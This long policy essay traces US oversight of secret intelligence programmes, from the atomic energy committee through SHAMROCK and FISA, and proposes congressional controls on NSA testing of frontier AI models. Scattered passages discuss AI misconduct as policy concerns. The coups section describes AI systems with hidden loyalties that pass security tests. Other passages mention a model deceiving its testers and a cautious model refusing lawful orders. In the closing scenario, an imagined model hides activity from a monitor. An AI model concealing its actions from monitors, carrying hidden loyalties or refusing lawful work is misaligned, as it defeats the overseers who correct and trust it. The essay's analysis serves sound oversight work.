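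Bessent also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", in remarks quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A civilian office could do this more easily than the NSA, which can't discuss its classified benchmarks with China, the country it most wants to keep them from. If the exchange became important, it would strengthen the case for giving CAISI a larger role.

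Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's later descriptions of their understanding varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to a person being involved before any "major military operation" begins. The second version would let a machine choose individual targets once a commander had started the operation. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

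Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. China is close enough to the American lead to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

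A working channel could also make government involvement last longer. It would need staff on duty, compulsory reports from companies and experts who could judge whether a strange event was an accident or an attack. Each government would have to keep doing this routine work even while relations were good, though it could give the work to a civilian agency.

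## What the oversight of secret agencies has shown

A standing role for military and intelligence agencies in frontier AI would involve classified tests, private briefings and incident reports that the public can't inspect. The United States has tried to supervise such secret work since 1946, through congressional committees, a secret court, inspectors general and an independent board. The results are the best available evidence of which controls work.

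### The committee that grew close to its programme

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, had nine senators and nine representatives, and nearly every nuclear bill went through it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains why many scholars consider it one of the most powerful committees Congress ever had:

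- By law, the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so it heard about decisions while they were still open. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work.
- It had about 20 staff, when most committees could hire four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow government experts.
- Its senators held the confirmation hearings for the commissioners.
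- From 1951, the commission had to wait 30 days before sharing nuclear secrets with another country, which gave the committee time to object.

Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the armed forces had. He found out only when he joined the joint committee in 1971.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew enough to challenge the Atomic Energy Commission, but it mostly wanted the commission to do more. Its members believed in nuclear power, pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and defended the commission's budget against other members of Congress. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody could clearly say which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Overseers who help make a decision have a reason to defend it later. Other legislators usually followed the committee's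 advice because they lacked the information to question it.

This closeness became a liability once the public began to worry about reactor safety. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Congress abolished the committee the next year. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the old committee as a model for supervising intelligence, but Congress didn't copy it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that congressional committees can't veto executive decisions, so a new version would lack one of the old committee's strongest powers.

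### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the armed forces access to every international telegram. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976, describes how the Army tried to keep reading foreign governments' messages in peacetime. In August 1945 it sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York.

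An official at ITT refused outright. A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the arrangement illegal. Army representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT gave in, and so did RCA. All three companies' lawyers had advised against cooperating. The executives wanted the attorney general to promise them protection, and they worried that the telegraph workers' union would expose them.

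In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution while Truman was in office, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. His office tried to change the law in 1948. A Senate committee approved the amendment in private, but Forrestal's representative didn't want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The companies got one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked again.

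The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA in 1952. At first, workers sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand to find foreign governments' messages. When RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the NSA could search them by computer, including for the names of particular Americans. This greatly widened the programme without anyone approving it again. In the programme's last few years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

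Hardly anyone knew enough about SHAMROCK to object to it. Within the NSA, only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. The long-serving deputy director, Louis Tordella, testified that as far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of it. In 1968 a Western Union vice president came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room and had to find out whose it was. The NSA courier said he was from the Defense Department and didn't know the basis for the arrangement.

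Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA explained that the telegrams had become less useful and the risk of exposure had grown. It didn't mention the legal doubts that the companies' lawyers had raised thirty years earlier.

Lawyers were more effective against a related programme. From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA "watch lists" of people whose international messages they wanted, and by the late 1960s these included antiwar and civil rights activists. Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, discovered the lists in 1973 while checking whether agencies had spied on defendants in a criminal case. He and the attorney general told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable. The NSA's new director, Lew Allen, had already stopped distributing the messages, and the lists ended that year. Petersen had legal authority and no stake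 in the programme, but he found it only because he had to ask about surveillance for a prosecution.

### The Church Committee

The Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church of Idaho in January 1975, after press reports of illegal spying on Americans. The committee assigned two staff members to investigate the NSA. One of them, Snider, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was 30 and that he and many of his colleagues were unfamiliar with foreign intelligence.

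The Church Committee's investigators were inexperienced but persistent. After finding a reference to copied telegrams in another inquiry's files, they asked the NSA about SHAMROCK in June 1975, but officials wouldn't confirm it. In July the agency offered to brief only Church and the committee's senior Republican. After newspapers published parts of the story, the NSA gave the committee its first detailed account in September. The administration refused to provide witnesses for a public session, so Church read the findings into the record himself on 6 November.

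Even with a Senate mandate, the committee's investigators depended on the NSA to search its own files, and they didn't get everything. In March 1976, as the committee was about to print its report, the Defense Department announced that the NSA had "discovered" a file on SHAMROCK held by a lower-level employee. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives in April. The new papers changed some details but not the main findings.

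The Church Committee's power came from publicity and from the laws that followed, since it couldn't order a programme to stop. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House did so in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve spying on people inside the United States.

### How the permanent system worked

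The new committees received the same right to be "fully and currently informed" that the atomic committee had, but they have used it less forcefully. One reason is that a president can limit the most sensitive briefings to a few congressional leaders. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without going to the surveillance court. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who attended a briefing in 2003, wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules prevented. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the public learned of the programme only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*.

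Inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside an agency, had similar trouble. The NSA's inspector general learned of Bush's programme about ten months after it began. Inspectors can read an agency's files and interview its staff, but they can only recommend changes. Congress's auditors could have added technical help, but their authority over intelligence agencies has long been disputed. The Congressional Research Service (2007) included clarifying that authority in its list of reform proposals, some of which were already old.

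The surveillance court has more power, because agencies need its approval for many kinds of surveillance. Ordinary federal judges take turns serving on it, and they usually hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 they rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure understates the court's influence, since officials often revise an application when a judge objects. Over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially or were withdrawn. But the judges have no investigators of their own and rely on the agencies to report violations.

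### The telephone records

In June 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk since 2001, and the court had approved the collection since 2006.

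The government relied on section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts couldn't know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts. More than a dozen judges renewed the orders, but the court didn't issue a full opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme until August 2013, after the leak.

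An analyst could search the database only from a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The search could then cover that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each had 75 new contacts, one search would reach about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

In early 2009 the government told the court that this rule had failed. The NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton responded by requiring the agency to get court approval for individual searches, a restriction that lasted about six months. The NSA said the failure happened because nobody at the agency had fully understood how the whole system worked technically. Judges who relied on the agency's descriptions could not have understood it better. The court could act firmly once it knew of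 a problem, but it had taken almost three years to learn of this one.

The intelligence committees knew about the collection too. In 2011 the administration prepared a paper about it for all members of Congress, but the House committee's leaders didn't pass the paper on to other representatives. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so in public without revealing secrets.

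Ordinary courts had been unable to help because people couldn't prove the government was watching them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA programme for this reason in February 2013. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection.

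The fullest assessment of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan, five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can read classified files and publish its conclusions but can't order an agency to do anything. In January 2014 three members found that section 215 of the Patriot Act didn't provide a legal basis for the programme and recommended ending it. The other two thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to stopping a terrorist threat to the United States, but it also saw no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith.

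In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with phone companies and required the NSA to request those connected to a specific number or similar term. The Act also let the court call on outside lawyers and technical experts, and required the government to publish or summarise the court's most important rulings. In 2018 the NSA deleted about three years of records because technical failures had led companies to send it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system the next year.

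### The controls in 2026

The oversight board has lost much of its independence. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving too few members to act as a board. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) objects that he fired two of them without cause. Their lawyer told an appeals court panel that Congress had deliberately made the board independent when moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

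Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. An inspector general's office can carry on under new leadership, but its staff may be less willing to pursue a finding that embarrasses the president.

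Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, is more actively disputed. It lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. If a foreign target writes to a cousin in Ohio, the cousin's messages end up in the database too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that civil liberties groups cite one abuse in which the searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Like Anthropic, these groups worry that AI makes it easier to compile data about Americans.

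Congress gave section 702 an expiry date to make itself reconsider the law regularly. The House voted in April 2026 to extend it to 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill, and the law lapsed in June. The surveillance continued because the court's existing approvals run until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection. In November some senior members of both parties wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill, but reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

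The board's staff published a largely favourable review in the spring of 2026, summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The review found that the FBI followed the rules in 98.5 per cent of its searches for Americans' information, and that the number of these searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025.

Critics question what these figures count. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes reports of a secret court ruling against filter tools, which let staff narrow a broad search to particular people, including Americans. Agencies hadn't logged this filtering as a search, so auditors couldn't check it. The staff review says the FBI now records each use of its tool. Both accounts could be right, because a compliance rate measures only the activity an agency records.

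### What defenders of the system say

Secrecy has real uses. If a foreign government learns that the NSA can read its messages, it can change its codes within days, so a public hearing could destroy years of work. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy showed that legislators can handle such secrets while asking detailed questions. Section 702 also appears to be valuable, since almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information collected under it.

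Defenders can also point to a good record on legality and correction. In 2014 the oversight board, which had rejected the telephone programme, found the core of section 702 lawful. The NSA and the Justice Department reported the 2009 violations themselves. Allen suspended the distribution of watch-list messages two years before the Church Committee began its hearings. The committee accepted the NSA's claim that, with one exception, the agency had intercepted Americans' messages only through channels it was already monitoring for foreign intelligence. Outsiders also hear more about failures than successes, because the public does not find out when a judge persuades an agency to drop a bad plan.

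This reply is strongest on intentions, since most officials involved seem to have believed they were protecting the country. It is weaker on legality, because the judges who approved the telephone programme heard only the government's side, and an appeals court ruled against the programme when opponents finally got a hearing. Corrections also came slowly, with SHAMROCK lasting almost thirty years and bulk collection of telephone records fourteen.

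### The conditions under which oversight worked

None of the controls combined full information, technical skill, independence and the power to stop a programme.

| Control | What it could see | What it could stop | Technical skill | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nearly all nuclear work, before decisions | Money, appointments and some agreements | High: about 20 staff and borrowed experts | It shared the programme's goals |
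| Telegraph companies | What they handed over, but not its use | Their own cooperation | High on their own networks | They stopped asking questions |
| Church Committee | Whatever it could get agencies to produce | Nothing directly | Low at first | It was temporary and found SHAMROCK late |
| Intelligence committees | What agencies brief them on | Money, through legislation | Limited: small staffs, sometimes barred from briefings | Members couldn't warn the public |
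| Surveillance court | Applications and reported violations | Surveillance that needs its approval | Low; outside experts available since 2015 | It heard one side, and Bush bypassed it |
| Oversight board | Classified counterterrorism files | Nothing directly | Some, including a computer scientist until 2025 | Trump removed members |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files | Nothing directly | Moderate: access to agency specialists | They learned late, and Trump dismissed many |

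Oversight worked best under five conditions:

1. **Overseers learned of decisions early and from more than one source.** The atomic committee heard about plans while it could still change them. The surveillance court relied on the NSA's own reports and took years to discover that the search rules had failed.
2. **They had technical help that didn't depend on the agency.** Rockefeller couldn't consult his own staff, and the judges who approved the telephone programme relied on an agency that didn't fully understand its own system.
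3. **They could stop or restrict the work.** Walton changed the NSA's conduct within weeks because he controlled its access to the records. The oversight board reached a stronger conclusion in 2014, but the bulk collection continued for almost two more years.
4. **They had no stake in the programme and didn't owe their jobs to its supporters.** The atomic committee failed the first part of this test. The oversight board's members met it but turned out to be easy for a president to remove.
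5. **They could tell the public what the law allowed, even if operations stayed secret.** The largest reforms followed the disclosures of 1975 and 2013. The government could have published its reading of section 215 years earlier without naming a single target, and Congress could then have debated it without a leak.

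## Oversight that a standing role in AI would need

Meeting the five conditions for effective oversight in frontier AI would mostly require legislation. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted many bills that would help, but Congress had passed none.

The November elections changed which bills Congress could pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump can still veto bills, and if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

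Congress is most likely to enact this oversight through the yearly defence act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. They were still negotiating after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

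| Proposal | Main oversight provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2027, Senate version | Rules on human judgement and testing, a store of incident reports, a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Approved in committee; under negotiation with the House |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Senior sign-off, notice to Congress, limits on domestic analysis | Referred to a Senate committee in June |
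| HALO Act (Schiff) | A named commander for each weapon, records for later review | Referred to a Senate committee in June |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Compulsory NSA review with a deadline | Introduced on 10 November; referred to House committees |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Incident reports, independent audits, emergency orders | Introduced in June; Trahan is rewriting it |
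| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Safety plans, incident reports, due process, emergency powers | Outline only, published on 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Testing led by the civilian standards laboratory | Part of a policy framework from July |

### A charter that ends unless Congress renews it

Nguyen wants Congress to put parts of NSPM-11 into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons, once the Defense Department issues them, and the testing and accountability duties, with their ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A later president could not then cancel these duties without Congress. But copying the ban would change little, because it covers only surveillance that is already illegal. Congress would have to decide which practices to ban.

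A charter for testing commercial models would also name the lead office and list what officials may do with a model a company hands over. An expiry date, which Congress already uses in surveillance law, would force members to review the arrangement after three or four years. Such a date can fail, as it did with Section 702, when surveillance continued after the law expired and members felt little pressure to settle the argument. An expiry date for model testing would need to stop the work itself, for instance by requiring agencies to delete their copies of unreleased models.

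Having to seek renewal creates uncertainty. Specialists may not join an office that could close in three years, and an unrelated quarrel can hold up a renewal. Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now*, recalls that the section 702 debate got caught up in a fight over Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence. Security officials could reasonably object that foreign hackers won't pause while Congress argues. A short automatic extension would help, provided Congress could use it only once.

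### Keeping testers apart from attackers

Since 2010 the NSA's director has normally also led US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In 2013 a review group that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and offensive staff in 2016.

For frontier models, Congress could require a narrower separation, in which the people who test an unreleased model work under a different chief from those who break into foreign systems. The testers could not give those colleagues the model, or any unrepaired flaw the model has found, until the trusted partners have had time to protect themselves. The companies would then have less reason to fear that a model they hand over will help an intelligence service break into systems before it helps anyone else.

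Senator Mark Warner would go further and give the lead to the civilian standards laboratory, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead have the Commerce Department write the rules but the NSA review every covered model, for chemical, biological and radiological dangers as well as cyber ones. Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews.

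Separate teams would be hard to staff because few people are good at this work and the best testers are often experienced attackers, so both teams would compete for the same recruits. A rule that lets people change teams only between projects would waste less of their skill, but it would also let them take what they knew to the other team.

Other reforms can accidentally undo the separation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would make AI contractors report stolen weights, tampered training data and newly discovered weaknesses in their models to the Defense Department. The department would pass each report to both Cyber Command and the NSA's AI Security Center. Informing Cyber Command makes sense if a foreign service has stolen a model. But a weakness in one company's model may also exist in a rival's or in a Chinese one, and Cyber Command would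 have reason to exploit it.

### Overseers who understand what they read

Members of Congress can't question a classified test if nobody on their staff can tell a good test from a bad one. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which explained technical subjects to members, from 1972 until a new majority ended its funding in 1995. A similar team for AI would need high security clearances and the right to rerun tests. A staff of twenty, the same size as that of the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, would cost about $6 million a year at $300,000 per person.

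Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation, but the evaluators could be inside the executive branch. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must cooperate with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, but may withhold information about their core intelligence work. They could withhold the results of model testing unless Congress stated that this exception did not cover such testing.

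Members also disagree about which committee should supervise. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December. A single committee could build expertise, as the atomic committee did, but it could also become as attached to the programme as that committee was. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, plans to revive its investigations subcommittee and examine the department's contracts with private companies, which he could start doing in January without a new law.

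Agencies usually object to more cleared staff because each one is another possible leak. The concern is reasonable, since an unreleased model would be very valuable to a spy. Staff could reduce the risk by doing most of their work inside the testers' own secure rooms and taking nothing away.

The public needs much less detail. A yearly unclassified report could state how many models were tested and labelled as covered, the average time taken, every request to delay a release, and how many of the flaws found were disclosed or kept secret. Intelligence officials already publish yearly statistics on surveillance. Such a report would answer part of Hickok's complaint about secrecy. With so few developers, readers could often guess whose model had scored highly, but publishing the figures six months late would reduce the harm.

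People speak less freely about accidents when their words can be used against them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one response, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a board inside CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board couldn't punish anyone, and nobody would face liability on the basis of its findings.

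### A way to contest the label

If the NSA labels a model as covered, its developer may face other rules too. Wilson Sonsini calls such a model a strong candidate for export controls, and the order's promise not to require licences does not address those. An appeal would therefore protect a company from possible further regulation as well as embarrassment, and would show officials where their test was wrong.

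A 2014 case suggests how an appeal could work without exposing secrets. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Ralls should have had notice and a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but it didn't require the government to hand over classified material. For a frontier model, the NSA could give the developer a short unclassified explanation and let a few of its cleared engineers examine the disputed tasks. Experts from outside the agency could then rerun the test, and a judge could review the result.

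The Center for American Progress wants developers to have access to the courts. As outlined, the House SAFE AI Act would provide due process and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the details.

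The American AI Security Act needs an appeals process more than the present order does, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Its strongest protection for developers is a deadline. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and if it missed the deadline the company could release the model. This discourages official delay, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because a testing team was short of staff. The FRONTIER Act would address that danger differently, by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

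A developer could abuse appeals to wear officials down, or to learn enough about a secret test to pass it dishonestly. Tight deadlines and a reserve of unseen test tasks would make both harder.

### Limits on surveillance and weapons

Gillibrand's bill has the most detailed limits on surveillance. It would stop the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, from using AI to track Americans inside the country, map their contacts, give them threat scores or keep files on them. It would also forbid using AI on purchased, public or leaked data mainly to avoid existing protections, which addresses Anthropic's worry about scattered records. The bill exempts cyber defence and specific threats to military staff or buildings. Its limits wouldn't cover the FBI and the immigration agencies, which belong to other departments, so an administration could move the work there.

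Brown, a voting-rights organiser, wants Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The 2023 version would have required warrants to search Americans' messages collected under section 702. She also cites an FBI budget request for a programme against networks that campaign on migration, race and gender. Intelligence officials argue that warrants would cause delays when a foreign plot involves someone in the United States. A warrant rule could allow emergency searches that a judge reviews afterwards.

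The defence act is closer to passing and would require less on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the act largely endorses autonomous weapons but would require human supervision, a way to stop each system and records of how it chose targets. The act would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets, which Gillibrand would also ban. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

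Gillibrand would ban most weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves, with exceptions such as defending a base or ship against incoming missiles. This comes close to Anthropic's other limit. Commanders may object that, under such a ban, a drone that loses its radio link would be useless against an enemy whose drones need no link. In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put strong rules into this year's defence act, before autonomous systems spread further.

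The Senate committee's text would also give the department's operational test office the job of confirming that the systems work as expected against a capable enemy. The office may not be able to do this, because the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

### People who report problems and people who change sides

An engineer at an AI company may be the first to learn that a model deceived its testers, and an NSA analyst may be the first to learn that someone used it illegally. Both may have signed nondisclosure agreements. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar companies from punishing employees who report AI security flaws or legal violations. California already protects some staff at frontier developers. Scott Wiener, who wrote that law and won a House seat in November, wants federal protection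 too.

Staff at intelligence agencies can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it looks credible. If it does, the agency's head should send it to Congress within seven days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump and Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible and urgent. Letting inspectors general send complaints directly to the congressional intelligence committees would prevent agency heads from withholding them, but this would help less if presidents could dismiss inspectors general at will. Security officials worry that an employee who misjudges a programme could expose it. Committee staff with security clearances reduce that risk, because the employee can talk to someone authorised to hear the secret.

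The Senate version of the defence act would have Congress's auditors examine the department's nondisclosure agreements and study its protections for whistleblowers, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. This would only begin the work, since any gaps the study found would still need to be closed.

Company reports need a trustworthy recipient too. Under Gillibrand's bill, contractors would report to the under secretary for research and engineering, within 72 hours for theft or tampering and within seven days for worrying behaviour by a model. The department would then have another seven days to tell Congress. In 2026 the under secretary was Emil Michael, who had spent much of the year trying to exclude Anthropic. A company might hesitate to report a fault to an official who could use it as grounds for a ban. Sending a copy to Congress on the same day would at least create a second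 record.

The movement of staff between companies and agencies needs rules because the same people may write a test, sell to the testers and advise on the next contract. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled in office. Former officials can mostly still advise companies behind the scenes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed barring large defence contractors from hiring senior Defense Department officials for four years after they leave.

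A four-year ban would suit weapons buying better than AI, where a tester's knowledge goes out of date within months and a company may pay several times a government salary. Many specialists would refuse to join. Congress is also considering the BRIDGE AI Act, which would temporarily bring company and university specialists into CISA. A sensible rule for moves in either direction between government and industry might bar people for one year from testing a former employer's models, or from working for a developer whose models they tested, and require them to sell their shares in AI companies. The ban would need to cover part-time advisers, including executives who serve as reserve officers.

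### Stopping a leader from using AI to seize power

Soldiers and officials have sometimes defeated coups by refusing to take part. In August 1991 a Soviet commando unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways in which a few people could seize power:

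- A president or general replaces staff who might refuse with AI systems that obey one person.
- The head of an AI project builds a hidden loyalty into its models, which pass every security test and later act for that person once the armed forces use them.
- A small group keeps the strongest models to itself and uses them for planning, persuasion or cyber attacks that its opponents cannot match.

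The argument depends on AI that can do most of the work of officials and soldiers, and no armed force has handed that much of its work to AI. Safeguards are easier to add before that happens, because a leader who already commanded such systems could ignore new rules. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse that bind even the head of a project, audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to the strongest systems, and several independent suppliers for critical government work.

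NSPM-11 already favours several suppliers, though its aim was to keep the armed forces supplied. Its no-disable clause is less helpful, because it would also stop a company from cutting off a president who had turned a model against Congress. Restoring the company's ability to disable its models would give its chief executive power over the military, which Davidson and colleagues would also fear. A better check might be to store copies of the systems' activity logs with an inspector general and the courts, where nobody in the chain of command could erase them. An attacker could also target those copies, so the government would have to protect them as carefully as the systems themselves.

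Legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of the constitution or criminal law. Soldiers have the same duty to disobey plainly illegal orders. The difficulty is judging which orders are illegal. A cautious model could refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle, and one that relied on the president's own lawyers to interpret the law would refuse very little. Limiting refusals to obvious cases, such as orders to arrest legislators or stop an election, would avoid most of these mistakes.

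Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, worries about decisions that nobody outside the executive can see. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes AI that its users can't fully explain, operating inside agencies whose work is secret. She has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and tell the intelligence committees. Gillibrand's bill would similarly require a very senior defence official to approve each high-risk use. The armed services committees would be told about each new category 15 days before its first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Such rules would work badly against a coup, since the plotters wouldn't send the notice, but they might make preparations harder to disguise as routine work.

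Congress will soon have a chance to ask about this oversight. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the January report from the Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee must propose safeguards that keep humans in charge of decisions and prevent misuse.

### One model, two processes

An imaginary company, Alder, plans to give its new model to banks and power companies on 1 June 2027 and to the public a month later. On 1 April it asks the government whether the model counts as covered. The model scores 71 on the NSA's secret test, against a threshold of 70. Alder suspects that one task resembles a public exercise in the model's training data, which would have inflated the score.

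The government has the model from 2 May. It finds 40 unknown flaws in hospital software. One tester also notices that it hid some of its activity from a monitoring program. In late May, a White House official telephones to ask Alder to wait another month. Under the order, as far as its public text and the briefings on the framework show, events would go roughly like this:

| Step | Who knows | Who decides | Who can object |
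|---|---|---|---|
| The label | The NSA and the officials it consults; Alder learns what they choose to share | The NSA's director, with no deadline | Alder can complain but cannot see the tasks |
| Early access | Alder and the officials on the access log | Alder, by choosing to take part | Alder can refuse, at some commercial risk |
| The 40 flaws | The testers, and any agency they tell | Officials, through the existing process for flaws | Other agencies with a stake; hospitals don't know |
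| The hidden activity | The tester and her managers | Her managers, since the test covers only cyber skills | The tester, through an inspector general |
| The request to wait | Alder and the White House | Alder, which fears export controls | Alder can refuse; nobody else may hear of it |

Now suppose Congress has added a charter, separate testers, an appeal and protected channels. The NSA must answer by 15 April and give its reasons. Alder appeals on 20 April, and three outside experts replace the disputed task and rerun the test. The score is still 71, so the experts uphold the label on 2 May, in time for the review to start.

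| Step | Who knows | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Also Alder's cleared engineers, the outside experts and committee staff | The NSA's director, then the experts on appeal | Alder, before the experts and then a judge |
| Early access | Also auditors, who can inspect the log | Alder, under a charter that limits how officials use the model | Alder and the auditors, if attackers gain access |
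| The 40 flaws | The testers and the software's makers; attack staff must wait | The lead testing office, which discloses unless a board outside the NSA agrees to a delay | Agencies that want to keep a flaw, within a fixed time |
| The hidden activity | Also Alder and the committees | The lead office, which can ask for a wider test | The tester, directly to Congress |
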